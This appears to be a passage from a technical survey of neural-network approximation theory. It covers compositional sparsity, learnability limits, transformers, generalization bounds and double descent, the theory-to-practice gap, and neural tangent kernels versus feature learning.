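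Poggio and Fraser argue that every efficiently computable function can be built from simple parts with only a few inputs each. A function is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed grows polynomially with the length of the input. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a model computer with a head that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. The content of a cell after each step depends only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step. A run of 1,000 steps can reach about 1,000 cells, so about a million parts with three inputs each can reproduce the whole run.

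Hidden units can then replace the parts, because any part can be built from AND and NOT. For inputs 0 and 1, the ReLU unit $[x+y-1]_+$ computes AND, and $1-x$ computes NOT. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, a note that lists the language model GPT-5 under its author's name, Poggio (2025) works out the resulting network for inputs and outputs of any given precision. The network's size grows polynomially with the number of bits.

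This network receives the binary digits of the inputs, and its parts are logical operations. The rate $e^{-2/m}$ in Mhaskar and Poggio's theorem depends on parts that are smooth functions of real numbers, which the circuit argument doesn't supply.

### What the claim rules out

Poggio and Fraser's definition does not require the parts to be smooth, so it excludes no continuous function. Kolmogorov's formula writes every continuous function of eight variables using only addition and 153 functions of one variable. Before the definition appeared in its present form, Dahmen (2022) objected in *Compositional Sparsity, Approximation Classes, and Parametric Transport Equations* that limiting the number of variables per part is not enough. The approximation theorem does assume smooth parts, so the objection does not apply to it.

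Requiring efficient computation rules out nearly all functions. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, and circuits with up to 30,000 two-input gates can compute only a tiny fraction of them. For 100 bits, nearly all functions need more than $10^{27}$ gates. But no computer could evaluate those 100-bit functions by any method.

Poggio (2026) concludes in *A Perspective: Sparse Compositionality and Efficiently Computable Intelligence* that every function an AI model computes is compositionally sparse, because AI systems run on digital computers. The same is true of functions computed by polynomials, by kernel methods and by comparing an input with stored examples, so compositional sparsity cannot explain why deep networks do better than these methods. It does explain why a deep network of moderate size can represent whatever a practical program can compute. Poggio suggests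 that some functions of the brain, such as emotions and drives, may not be compositionally sparse.

To explain the advantage of depth, we would also need to know that networks with few layers cannot represent these functions at moderate size. Counting arguments show that hard functions exist, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that for threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, the separations proved for explicit functions fall far short of that hardness.

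### When the network has the wrong tree

The rates for deep networks apply when the network's connections include those of the function. For example, the target $x_1x_3+x_2x_4$, with all four inputs between −1 and 1, has a tree structure that pairs $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$. A network that instead pairs $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$, and passes on a single number from each pair, does not contain this tree.

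Because the first part is continuous, it must give the same number to some pair of opposite points $u$ and $-u$ on the unit circle in the $(x_1,x_2)$ plane. When $(x_3,x_4)=u$, the target is 1 at $(x_1,x_2)=u$ and −1 at $(x_1,x_2)=-u$, but the network returns the same value for both. Its uniform error is therefore at least 1, however many units each part has.

A network with all connections between neighbouring layers avoids this problem because it contains every pairing, but it needs many more parameters. The 700 units of the deep network in the table need about 2,800 parameters if they follow the tree, and about 104,000 if every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. That is still far fewer than the shallow bound, but Poggio and colleagues acknowledge that training has to fit all of them, and that how much harder this makes training depends on the learning algorithm.

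Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be related, so engineers know part of the structure in advance. Convolutional networks use this knowledge by having each unit take input from only a small patch of the layer below, with the same weights for every patch. Poggio and colleagues tested which of these two features matters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained five-layer networks with 3 by 3 patches, with and without shared weights, and compared them with fully connected networks of two and five layers. Both networks with local patches clearly outperformed the fully connected ones, including the one of equal depth. This supports the theorem's emphasis on small parts, although it doesn't show that the function that assigns the labels has a tree structure.

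### Learning the tree from examples

Even when a function has an efficient representation, it may be impossible to find one efficiently from examples. In 1986, assuming only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert, as much of cryptography does, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build functions that are quick to compute for anyone who has a secret key and look random to everyone else. These functions are compositionally sparse, but no efficient algorithm can predict their values at new inputs from examples. In *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) accept that this rules out learning compositionally sparse functions in general. They argue that many important subclasses are learnable, and that compositional sparsity still explains how deep networks represent, learn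 and generalize.

One such subclass is the staircase functions, for example $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs of 1 and −1. If the function were only $x_1x_2x_3$, a network couldn't tell which inputs matter by looking at them one at a time, because each is uncorrelated with the output. In the staircase, $x_1$ is correlated with the output by itself. Once a network has learned $x_1$, it can use the term $x_1x_2$ to identify $x_2$, and then $x_1x_2x_3$ to identify $x_3$. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that layer-by-layer training of specially designed networks learns such functions in polynomial time.

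*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) generalizes this: depth helps with learning when each intermediate step produces a simple signal that the next layer can detect statistically. Tree structure alone is not enough. The two newest separations fit this criterion. According to *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026), Dandi and colleagues showed in 2025 that deep networks trained by gradient descent learn certain hierarchical functions from far fewer examples than any shallow model. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves that layer-by-layer training of a network with $L$ layers efficiently learns staircase-like functions with $L$ levels. It also proves that networks with a constant number of layers, under certain limits on their weights and activation functions, cannot approximate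 a related class of deep quadratic functions. It is still an open question whether ordinary training of all layers at once also succeeds.

Even with perfect training, the known guarantees can be weak. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, study the network that best fits $n$ examples among networks of any width whose weights satisfy a size limit, including networks with more weights than examples. For a binary tree with eight inputs and parts of bounded slope, the expected squared error above the unavoidable minimum falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/20}$. Halving this bound takes about a million times as many examples. The best possible rate for functions of eight variables with bounded slope and no tree structure is faster, at $n^{-1/5}$. The new bound improves on the general one only when the number of inputs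 reaches 128. Huang and colleagues note that their bound may not be sharp, and earlier analyses of networks with fewer weights than examples give about $n^{-1/2}$ for the same tree.

Learning becomes much easier if the data include the intermediate results. With ten possible values per variable, a table of the eight-variable function has 100 million entries, while tables of its seven two-variable parts have 700 entries in total. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function can be learned if there are training examples for each of its parts.

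### Transformers

Large language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of information from other tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. Ordinary hidden units then process each token separately.

In 2019 Chulhee Yun and colleagues proved that transformers are universal approximators for continuous functions from sequences to sequences of a fixed length. A small example makes this plausible. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. If two tokens have scores $a$ and $b$ and carry the values 1 and 0, the average is

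$$\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}},$$

which is a sigmoid of the difference. Attention therefore has a sigmoid unit built in.

In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) proved a much more general result. Under mild assumptions, a family of feedforward networks of unlimited size and depth is universal exactly when it contains a non-affine operation, such as attention. Ismailov's theorem about KANs of unlimited depth has the same condition. Since nearly every architecture meets this condition, Kratsios and colleagues advise engineers to compare architectures by other properties, such as how easy they are to train.

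They also translate algorithms into networks step by step, which can give far smaller networks than constructions based on smoothness. Consider the shortest distances between all pairs of ten towns, given the lengths of the 45 direct roads. The standard algorithm checks, one town at a time, whether a detour through that town shortens any route. Each comparison is a minimum, and for positive numbers $\min(a,b)=[b]_+-[b-a]_+$ takes two ReLU units. Ten layers of 90 units therefore solve the problem exactly. A bound that uses only the limited slope of the 45-variable function would require on the order of $10^{45}$ units for an error of 0.1. Kratsios and colleagues contrast this with compositional sparsity as Poggio uses it, where the parts can be arbitrary smooth functions and each may take many units to approximate.

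Whether a trained transformer finds such a computation is a separate question. Poggio and Fraser conjecture that attention selects the inputs to each step by letting the step depend mainly on a few relevant tokens. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that when a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, known as chain-of-thought, each written step is a small part that the model can learn. As evidence of such steps inside a model, they cite a single short chain from an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first represented "Texas" internally and then produced "Austin". Poggio and Fraser leave open how well transformers recover the structure when the training data lack the intermediate results.

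Poggio's 2026 article argues that if efficient computation implies sparse structure, the ordinary hidden layers of a transformer must also be nearly sparse. Engineers can test this prediction, since it should be possible to remove most of these layers' weights with little retraining, leaving a number per unit that does not grow with the layer's width. The article mentions evidence that up to 99% of weights are removable in some cases, but names no study.

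The prediction does not follow from the theorem. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with a million random entries takes about two million additions and multiplications with two inputs each, so the computation is efficient and compositionally sparse. Yet deleting most of the entries would change the result. Successful heavy pruning would therefore be evidence about what training produces, and a failure would not disprove the theorem about efficient computation.

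## From a good approximation to one learned from data

Rates of approximation describe networks whose weights are chosen with full knowledge of the target. Training uses only examples, so a network that could come very close to the target may still end up far from it. In *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity*, a memo that became a journal article in 1996, Partha Niyogi and Girosi (1994) asked how many hidden units and how many examples an RBF network needs to predict well.

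### Too few units or too many

Their networks are sums of $n$ Gaussians of one fixed width with movable centres. The absolute values of the output weights add up to at most a fixed number $M$. The target is an average of such Gaussians with the same limit, so $n$ units can reach a squared error of order $1/n$. Let $\hat f$ be the network that best fits $N$ random, possibly noisy examples with $d$ inputs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

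$$\|f-\hat f\|^2\le\frac An+B\sqrt{\frac{nd\ln(nN)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. The first term bounds the approximation error and falls with the number of units. The second bounds the estimation error. It grows with $n$ because a network with more adjustable numbers has more ways to match the examples by luck, and it shrinks as the number of examples grows.

Niyogi and Girosi set $A$ and $B$ to 1, ignored $\delta$, and found that the bound is smallest when $n^3$ is about $4N/(d\ln(nN))$. For five inputs and 10,000 examples, this gives about nine units.

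| Units | Approximation term | Estimation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.068 | 1.068 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.124 | 0.458 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.227 | 0.338 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.435 | 0.468 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.831 | 0.841 |

With ten million examples, the best size rises only to about 73 units and the bound falls to 0.041. These sizes are not recommendations, since the true constants are not 1. One plot in the memo pairs networks of 1,000 to 2,000 units with $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ examples. Barron had already proved a bound for sigmoid networks with a smaller estimation term, of order $nd\ln N/N$. With constants of 1, that bound allows 15 units in the example and gives an error of 0.14. Krzyzak and Linder (1996), in *Radial Basis Function Networks and Complexity Regularization in Function Learning*, removed some of the limits on the weights and trained the network with a penalty on its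 complexity.

The bound $M$ guarantees that a best-fitting network exists, because it rules out the huge output weights of merging Gaussians, and a Gaussian whose centre goes to infinity contributes nothing in the limit. According to a footnote in the memo, however, a best fit might not exist, but a nearly best one is enough for the theorem.

### Networks that fit their data exactly

If the number of units grows in proportion to the number of examples, the bound does not go to zero. Niyogi and Girosi pointed out that this does not prove that such networks fail to learn, because an upper bound can be too pessimistic. The bound did turn out to be too pessimistic, since modern networks often have more weights than training examples and fit the data exactly, yet predict well. For example, the largest ReLU network in Ni and colleagues' test could memorize random labels for handwritten digits,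 yet it performed better than the smaller ones when trained on the true labels. A bound based on everything a network can fit is not useful in such a case.

Part of the explanation is that the number of units can be the wrong measure of complexity. Let a function's score be the average product of its values with one pattern of random noise on the training inputs. If every Gaussian unit scores at most 0.05 in absolute value, then a network whose absolute output weights add up to $M$ scores at most $0.05M$, however many units it has, because its score is the weighted sum of the units' scores. If $M$ is limited, the estimation term therefore need not grow with the number of units $n$. Peter Bartlett proved bounds of this kind for classification in 1996, showing that the size of the weights can matter more than their number.

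Networks that fit noisy data exactly need a further explanation, because the noise does end up in their weights. Linear regression shows how this can be harmless. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of 100 independent Gaussian inputs, plus noise. The signal has variance 1 and the noise 0.04. Five of the inputs carry 40% of the signal's variance, and the other 95 share the rest equally. With 40 examples, we fit the output using only the first $p$ inputs. For $p$ above 40, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and we take the one with the smallest sum of squares. A formula that Mikhail Belkin, Daniel Hsu and Ji Xu published in 2020 gives the expected squared error on a new example:

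| Inputs used | Fits the 40 examples exactly | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1.04 |
| 5 | no | 0.73 |
| 20 | no | 1.12 |
| 38 | no | 16.8 |
| 42 | yes | 16.7 |
| 60 | yes | 1.16 |
| 100 | yes | 0.67 |

Up to 38 inputs, the results in the table follow the pattern of Niyogi and Girosi's bound. Near 40 inputs, very few sets of weights fit the data, and the weights must be very large to fit the noise. With 100 inputs, many sets of weights fit the data, and the smallest weights spread the noise thinly over many inputs. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019.

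In linear regression, gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, even without a penalty. Every update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights are always a combination of those inputs. Only one exact fit has that form, and it is the smallest one.

For deep networks the corresponding rule is not known in general. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) suggests that very large networks generalize by finding the most parsimonious exact fit, but still lists when and why they generalize as a central open question. Exact fits also change what matters in Girosi and Poggio's question. A best approximation on the training points then exists, but it is one of infinitely many, and the quality of the predictions depends on which one training produces.

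### Accurate networks that training does not find

Researchers can check how close training comes to the best network by using targets with known formulas. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained fully connected ReLU networks with up to 20 hidden layers on exact function values at up to about 1,000 random points in a cube. They repeated each test on 20 random sets of points and measured the $L^2$ error relative to the size of the target, using 1.86 million test points when the target had eight inputs.

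They compared the networks with compressed sensing, which fits the samples with a sum of a few polynomials chosen from about 3,000 candidates.

| Target | Inputs | Best networks | Compressed sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exp(-(\cos x_1+\dots+\cos x_8)/64)$ | 8 | at most 3 correct digits | nearly 8 digits |
| A less smooth ratio of products | 8 | error about 0.004 | error about 0.02 |
| 1 on one side of a tilted plane, 0 on the other | 2 and 4 | at most 2 digits | does not converge |

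The first target has derivatives of every order, and in theory small networks can approximate it extremely well. Three digits of accuracy is even less impressive than it sounds, because this function varies so little that the best constant is already within about 0.6% of it. Adcock and Dexter set the error tolerance for compressed sensing using the target's true coefficients, which a user would not have. That advantage is unlikely to account for a gap of five digits, but the choice of target also matters, and the networks did better than compressed sensing on the less smooth function.

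Training fell short on the third target. A close match to its jump needs a steep ramp with a very large weight, but the weights stayed moderate in the experiments. Training started with weights close to zero and took ever smaller steps, so it may never have reached such ramps. Some larger networks, with 20 hidden layers of 800 units, instead matched the training data closely but had sharp spikes between the points.

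Adcock and Dexter also proved that a suitable network and training procedure can match the guarantees of compressed sensing. The network is built to emulate polynomials, so it does no better than they do and, like them, approximates functions with jumps poorly. Adcock and Dexter tested only one kind of network and one loss function, and expected other choices to do better.

### Spikes that the samples miss

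Better training cannot close the whole gap, because the samples may not contain enough information. With ten inputs between 0 and 1, a network with 21 ReLU units can compute the spike

$$\Big[\,1-20\sum_{i=1}^{10}|x_i-t_i|\,\Big]_+ ,$$

since each absolute value takes two units and the outer bracket takes one more. The spike has height 1 at the point $t$ and is zero outside a small cube of side 0.1 around it. Ten billion such cubes fit into the input region. If an algorithm looks at fewer than ten billion points, it misses at least one of the cubes. When the target is a spike in that cube, the algorithm sees only zeros, and it also sees only zeros when the target is the same spike upside down. It returns the same function in both cases, so its uniform error is at least 1 for one of them. Choosing each point in the light of earlier answers does not help, because the earlier answers are all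 zero.

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, used such spikes to prove a general theorem. It covers all functions that, for every $n$, ReLU networks with $n$ non-zero weights can approximate with a uniform error of at most $n^{-\alpha}$. However large $\alpha$ is, any algorithm that guarantees a uniform error of $\varepsilon$ for all these functions needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples. With $d = 10$ inputs, halving the error multiplies this bound by about a thousand. Deeper networks can build steep spikes with fewer weights, and if the depth has no limit, the guaranteed error falls more slowly than any power of the number of samples.

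Polynomials do not have this gap, because a polynomial of low degree cannot form a narrow spike at an arbitrary place, and the number of samples needed to find a good polynomial is roughly the number of its coefficients. Networks can adjust their hidden units, which gives them their advantage over a fixed basis but also lets them form a spike between the samples, where the data do not reveal it.

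The gap is smaller for average error, because a spike in a ten-billionth of the input region barely changes the average. Grohs and Voigtlaender showed that the $L^2$ error cannot fall faster than $N^{-3/2}$ over the whole class, and that for large $\alpha$ some method almost achieves $N^{-1/2}$. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, tightened the limit to $N^{-(1/2+1/d)}$. With 100 inputs, reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 90 times as many samples, even if the approximating network would need only a few more weights. They also extended the result to neural operators, which are networks that map one function to another, such as the present state of a fluid to a later one. For neural operators, the $L^2$ error cannot fall faster than $N^{-1/2}$.

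Rates leave out constants, so *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) calculates explicit sample counts. One example covers ReLU networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units, and weights of at most 2. These networks have at most about 11,000 weights each, but a method that can learn any of them to a uniform error of 1/1024 would need more than $10^{160}$ samples. For $L^2$ error, the number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. A milder version of the problem appears in ordinary training. When Berner and colleagues fitted a network to 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable, its average error was 0.0028 but its largest was 0.19.

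Grohs and Voigtlaender concluded that deep learning is unsuitable where high uniform accuracy matters, if all one knows is that networks can approximate the target well. Usually one knows, or can reasonably assume, something more. Barron's condition, for example, limits the slope of the target, and the ten-input spike has a Barron constant of at least 63. For targets with a moderate constant, Barron's bound shows that far fewer samples are enough. So the theorem shows that a fast rate of approximation does not by itself imply that a network can learn the target from a reasonable number of samples, but it does not show that learning fails on the tasks people care about.

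### Very wide networks as fixed kernels

Under some conditions, training hardly uses the freedom to adjust the hidden units. Take a network with $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m c_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

and start it with random weights of ordinary size, around 1. Changing one weight by a small amount changes the output by about $1/\sqrt m$ times as much. If all $m$ units move by $1/\sqrt m$ in helpful directions, the output changes by about $m\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}=1$. With a million units, a movement of 0.001 per weight is therefore enough to fit data of ordinary size, and the hidden units finish almost where they started.

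With such small movements, the network is nearly linear in its weights:

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The derivatives at the starting weights $w_0$ serve as a fixed basis. Gradient descent moves the weights along these derivatives at the training points, so the change in the function has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w_0).$$

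Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced $K$ in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. They proved that, in the limit of infinite width, $K$ does not depend on the random initialization and stays constant during training. Training until the squared error reaches zero gives weights $a$ that solve $Ka=y-f_0$, where $f_0$ lists the initial outputs at the training points. Apart from the initial function, these are the equations of Poggio and Girosi's regularization network at $\lambda=0$.

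Lin Chen and Sheng Xu proved in 2020 that the tangent kernel of a deep ReLU network defines the same function space as the Laplace kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|}$ when inputs have length 1. For functions of one real variable, the Laplace kernel corresponds to the familiar roughness penalty $\int(f^2+f'^2)\,dx$.

A network in this regime has the stability that Girosi and Poggio wanted, but also the weakness of a fixed basis. The trained function is a combination of $N$ fixed functions, one for each example, so Barron's lower bound applies with $N$ in place of the number of units. Much of the advantage of depth also disappears. Alberto Bietti and Francis Bach showed in 2021 that the kernels of deep and shallow ReLU networks give essentially the same function spaces.

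### When real networks learn features

Whether a wide network stays in the kernel regime depends on how it is scaled. If the sum is multiplied by $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, each weight has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1, so the hidden units change substantially at any width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out in 2021 which scalings lead to a fixed kernel at infinite width and which let the network learn features, meaning hidden units adapted to the data.

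Experiments suggest that successful networks do learn features. In 2019, Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach compared convolutional networks with their linearized versions on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The ordinary networks classified around 90% of new images correctly, and the linearized ones around 60%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to kernels, since the linearized networks did not fit even their training data well. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network exactly and reached 77% accuracy, about six percentage points below the corresponding finite network trained without the usual aids.

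In 2020 Stanislav Fort and colleagues tracked the tangent kernel of several networks during training and found that it changed fastest in the first few passes over the data. After three or four passes, the updated kernel outperformed the initial one by a factor of three. The initial kernel therefore accounts for part of a trained network's performance, and the rest comes from how training changes the kernel.

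One can also give a kernel method some ability to learn features, as Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Belkin and colleagues did in a 2024 paper. Their method alternates between solving the kernel equations and updating a matrix that determines which directions in input space count most in the distance between two inputs. Poggio and Girosi's HyperBF networks had a learned matrix of the same kind in 1989.

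### What approximation theory is worth

Mhaskar and colleagues, themselves approximation theorists, argue that approximation theory should be central to the foundations of machine learning but is used mainly as a rough guide to model size. They consider even that use misleading, because existence proofs and constructive proofs can give very different approximation rates for the same functions. They also argue that if a proof constructs the network, there is no need to minimize the training error.

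They also object to judging a model by its average error. One of their examples approximates $|\cos x|^{1/4}$, which has a sharp cusp wherever the cosine is zero. The Fourier sum of degree 128 is the best $L^2$ approximation among trigonometric sums of degree at most 128, but it is accurate to within 0.0001 at only 1.6% of points. Another sum from the same set, with its high-frequency terms gradually reduced, cannot have a smaller $L^2$ error, yet it reaches that accuracy at 56% of points. This is because the cusps reduce the Fourier sum's accuracy almost everywhere but affect the other sum mainly nearby.

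Their alternative is to write down the answer without any training:

$$F(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N y_j\,\Phi(x\cdot x_j),$$

where $\Phi$ is a fixed kernel concentrated near $x=x_j$. Each example gets one hidden unit, and its output weight is simply the example's value divided by $N$. If the data lie on a curved surface of dimension $q$ inside a higher-dimensional sphere, the formula requires only the value of $q$. It approximates the target times the density of the data, so one has to divide by an estimate of the density, which the same formula provides. Mhaskar and colleagues report that methods of this kind outperformed deep networks at predicting blood sugar and at recognizing gestures from radio signals.

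The guarantee still weakens quickly as the dimension grows. For a target with one derivative, halving the error bound takes about 16 times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and about four million times as many on a 20-dimensional one. The formula also does not learn which inputs matter. Mhaskar and colleagues concede that classical theory also fits machine learning poorly because it assumes that the user chooses the sample points, the values have no noise, and the data fill a known region.

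The opposing view is that approximation was never the main obstacle. *Machine Learning* (2025) credits the rise of deep learning to large labelled data sets, faster computing, the ReLU, and better methods of initialization, optimization and regularization. The timing supports this view, since Leshno and colleagues completed the universality theorem for one hidden layer in 1993, but the breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012, with a network trained on a large labelled set of photographs. *Mathematics of Data Science* says that universal approximation "sheds little light on the success of deep learning".

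Better results about efficiency also don't guarantee that a good approximation can be learned from data. As with the cryptographic functions, an efficient network can exist that no efficient training method will find. This limits how much such results can explain, although *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) calls the greater expressive power of depth a "rigorous mathematical explanation" for the use of deep networks.

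The evidence suggests that the better method depends on the task. When the target is known to be smooth and samples are hard to obtain, as in much scientific computing, methods built on approximation theory can beat trained networks by a wide margin, as they do on Adcock and Dexter's first target. For photographs or text, nobody can write down the right class of functions in advance, and the best results have come from networks that learn their own features. Approximation theory can still rule out some methods there, as Barron's lower bound does for fixed bases.

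Mhaskar and colleagues call the usual account of feature learning a vicious circle because it attributes a network's success to finding the right features, then uses that success as evidence that the network found them. The results on staircase functions avoid this circularity for a few kinds of target by proving in advance which inputs layer-by-layer training will pick out.
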